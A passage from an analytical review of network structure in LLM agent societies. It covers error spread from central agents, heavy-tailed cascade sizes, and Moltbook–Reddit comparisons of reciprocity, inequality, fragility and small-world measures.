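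The experiment's design produces part of this pattern. The program that arranged the meetings selected the more prominent type more often, then picked a random agent of that type. Agents decided only whether to accept and how much to grant. The prompts to recipients also included the sender's model and role, with an instruction to consider how persuasive and confident the request was. GPT-4.1 agents may have done well partly because of their name, and explainers partly because their role suits writing a persuasive paragraph. Hiding the names and roles would test this.

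### Errors from the centre and the edge

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the networks and ran five more rounds, in which every agent read messages from all its sources. They repeated this for 50 questions and counted the agents that gave false or correct answers in each round. False claims from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from peripheral agents often stayed contained. Correct evidence also spread better from central agents. Correct answers became more common from round to round if the central agents were the reliable ones, and false answers became more common otherwise.

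This matches what Xie and colleagues found when they planted errors at the hub and at the edge of four-agent teams, but here the agents had helped to form the network, so position alone may not explain the result. Agents became central partly because others found their messages convincing, and convincing messages would probably spread further from any position. Moving the same agent between the centre and the edge would separate the effect of its position from the effect of how convincing it is.

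Zhang and Krishnamurthy also weakened the links from the favoured type to the other type. Accuracy rose modestly when the favoured type was the less reliable of the two and fell when it was the more reliable. Reducing a hub's influence therefore helps only if the hub is a poor source.

### Activity that gathers around a few claims

Agents can concentrate their work on a few claims even when someone else has fixed the network. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents. The teams worked on coding, question answering, planning and reasoning, and their networks included chains, stars, trees and complete graphs. In this study, a cascade is all the later work that traces back to one claim, such as delegating part of it, revising it, contradicting it or merging it with others. Its size is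 the amount of that work, not the share of agents that adopt the claim.

The sizes fit a truncated power law:

P(x) ∝ x^(−α) e^(−x/x_c)

The first factor is an ordinary power law, and the second makes sizes far above x_c very rare. For total activity per cascade, α is 2.22, and the largest cascade had 1,320 steps. This formula fitted better than a pure power law or a log-normal, another common heavy-tailed distribution. Venkatesh and Cui say α generally falls between 2 and 3, but their results for separate tasks and networks range from 1.82 to 3.07.

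They explain the pattern by preferential attachment to claims, using the rule k^μ, where k is a claim's past activity instead of an agent's degree. Agents whose claims attract attention early keep getting drawn back into the work. In large teams, the busiest 10% of active agents did up to 34% of the work, 24 percentage points more than an equal share, and this excess grew with team size.

The largest cascade grew roughly as N^0.85 for N agents, so a team 64 times as large had a largest cascade about 34 times as large. This could happen even if agents behaved the same way in large teams as in small ones, because the researchers gave larger teams more work. More work produces more cascades, and a larger sample from the same heavy-tailed distribution usually contains a larger maximum. If the number of cascades is proportional to N, a distribution with an exponent of 2.22 implies growth of N^0.82,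 close to the measured N^0.85. A measure of how often agents combined results fell from 0.21 to 0.07 as teams and cascades grew, which is better evidence of a real change.

### Replies on Moltbook and Reddit

Moltbook provides much larger networks, in which no experimenter decided who would meet. Its feed still influenced what agents read, and researchers can't verify that an agent was behind each account. People therefore chose some of the links.

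Even basic measurements depend on what counts as a link. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,083 accounts from the first twelve days and found that only 1.0% of links were reciprocated. *A Comparative Analysis of Social Network Topology in Reddit and Moltbook* (Zhu, Tyson and Hui, 2026) found 13.6% over almost the same period, and compared it with a week of Reddit from December 2025.

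| Network | What counts as a link | Links that run both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, Price and colleagues | a comment directly on a post | 1.0% |
| Moltbook, Zhu and colleagues | a comment on a post or a reply to a comment | 13.6% |
| Moltbook, Holtz | a comment on a post or a reply to a comment | 19.7% |
| Reddit, Zhu and colleagues | a comment on a post or a reply to a comment | 31.0% |

Price and colleagues count a link between two agents as two-way only if each has commented on one of the other's posts. They miss replies to comments, because Moltbook's interface gave them only the comments directly below a post. Since 41% of the accounts only posted and 32% only commented, at most 27% could have a two-way link. The 1% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents answer one another.

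Accounts also disappeared quickly. The median time between an account's first and last action was 2.48 minutes, and 46% of accounts acted only once. An account that posts once and leaves can receive comments but never return them. The data end after twelve days, so they understate the lifetimes of accounts that joined near the end.

Even the higher figures are below the 30–70% that Holtz cites for some human social networks. Automated posts account for part of the gap. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that removing posts that only carried out cryptocurrency transactions made the low reciprocity and shallow threads much less pronounced.

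The difference from Reddit doesn't seem to be just an effect of Moltbook's launch. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared six months of Moltbook with six months of Reddit in 2008, soon after Reddit let users create communities. Exchanges on Moltbook were still mostly one-way and broadcast-like, while Reddit had more mutual replies and chains. On Moltbook, 25% of accounts ever commented, compared with 41% on early Reddit, which would explain some of this difference.

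Most of the gap between the centralisation scores of Moltbook and Reddit is due to the size of the two networks. Zhu and colleagues report a score of 0.444 for Moltbook and 0.0027 for Reddit, where 1 would mean that a single account comments on everyone and nobody else comments. The score is roughly the largest number of accounts that anyone commented on, divided by the size of the network. The scores imply that the account that commented on the most others reached about 17,600 accounts on Moltbook and about 21,000 on Reddit, which had 200 times as many users in the data. Reaching 21,000 people in a week suggests that the researchers' filter missed some of Reddit's bots.

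### Attention and bridges

Price and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all accounts have the same amount and approaches 1 when one account has everything. It was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. Without those accounts, the coefficient for upvotes was still 0.786.

This extreme inequality may be weak evidence of what agents preferred. One post had 886,840 upvotes, although only 15,083 accounts in the data had posted or commented. Most of its votes must have come from accounts with no posts or comments in the data, or from repeated voting, and the data don't identify voters.

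Early accounts received far more upvotes than late ones, as preferential attachment predicts. The first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter averaged 1.9. However, the late accounts had less time to collect votes and more competition for them. The medians, 21 and 1, also differ far less than the means.

Two accounts had far higher betweenness than the rest. The second scored about half as high as the first, and the third less than a fifth as high. Neither of the top two was among the ten best-connected accounts, so they look like bridges rather than hubs. But this graph links two accounts if they posted in the same community, whether or not they read each other. Before Price and colleagues removed the weaker links, it joined about 60% of all possible pairs, mainly because of one very large community. An account could become a bridge by posting in two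 communities without reading anything in either, so high betweenness doesn't show that claims passed through it.

### Removing accounts

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues' *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026) built a network from the comments of 39,924 Moltbook users. They removed the least-connected accounts layer by layer, as Kitsak and colleagues did with human networks, and found a core of 343 accounts (0.9%), each linked to at least 102 others in the core. The network as a whole only weakly matched the ideal pattern of a dense core and sparse periphery, scoring about 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match.

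They then removed accounts and measured the largest group that stayed connected, as a share of its original size.

| Accounts removed | At random | Those that most others commented on | Those that commented on most others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing accounts at random disconnected few of the remaining ones. After 20% of accounts were removed, the connected group was still 78% of its original size, close to the maximum possible of about 80%. But removing only the 1% of accounts that commented most widely disconnected about a quarter of the network.

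Prolific commenters mattered more than popular accounts for keeping the network connected, probably because many accounts had few links other than a comment from one of the few accounts that flooded the platform. Removing a flooding account cuts off the accounts that only it had answered, which is a different kind of fragility from losing a hub that many agents read.

The test also ignores the direction of links, so it can't show how far a claim would travel. Ignoring direction, 99.9% of accounts belonged to one connected group, but only 33.5% could all reach one another by following links in their actual direction. Zhu and colleagues found a similar share on Moltbook (37.5%) and a larger one on Reddit (55.0%). On both platforms, removing a prolific commenter may therefore break routes that few claims could have used.

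Hubs persisted from week to week. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports that the Gini coefficient for the number of links was above 0.59 in each of eight weeks. It also reports a coefficient of 0.78 for Moltbook after data cleaning, compared with 0.37 for face-to-face contacts between people. The comparison is weak because a person can meet only a limited number of people in a day, while a script can comment on thousands of posts.

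### Heavy tails, power laws and small worlds

All of these Moltbook networks have heavy-tailed degree distributions, but the evidence for a power law is mixed. A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are much more common than in an exponential distribution. A power law is a specific kind of heavy tail in which doubling the degree always divides the share of agents with that degree by the same factor.

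Zhu and colleagues fitted a power-law exponent of 2.17 to the number of accounts that commented on each account, while Sodano and colleagues fitted 1.53 using almost the same number of accounts from the same platform. Sodano and colleagues fitted the entire range, starting from accounts with one commenter, which may explain part of the difference. Their fitted curve misestimated the share of accounts up to a given degree by as much as 19 percentage points, and they concluded that the network isn't strictly scale-free. The largest error for Zhu and colleagues was 4 points, a much better fit, though other heavy-tailed distributions might fit equally well.

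Missing data can also distort the tail. Price and colleagues could collect at most 100 comments per post, so their data is missing at least 900 comments from any post that had 1,000. This makes the largest hubs look smaller than they were. The experiments are too small. Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks also have heavy tails, but 100 agents are far too few to identify a power law, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert think it could take millions.

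Moltbook also resembles a small-world graph by some measures. In Holtz's network, the average path length was 2.91, about the same as in a random graph of equal size and density, but mean local clustering was 0.470, compared with about 0.004 in the random graph. However, Moltbook has hubs, which a Watts–Strogatz graph lacks, and hubs alone can produce high local clustering. For example, an account whose only two neighbours are prolific commenters has the maximum clustering score if those two also comment on each other. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes a much smaller network as small-world because its average path length is 3.44. But random graphs also have short paths, and Watts and Strogatz's definition requires high clustering as well, which that network lacks.

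The tail of the degree distribution affects how easily cascades start. In scale-free graphs, the cascade threshold falls toward zero as the population grows, because the largest hubs keep gaining connections. If connections per agent are capped, because agents can read only so much or a feed shows only so many accounts, the threshold stops falling, however many agents join.
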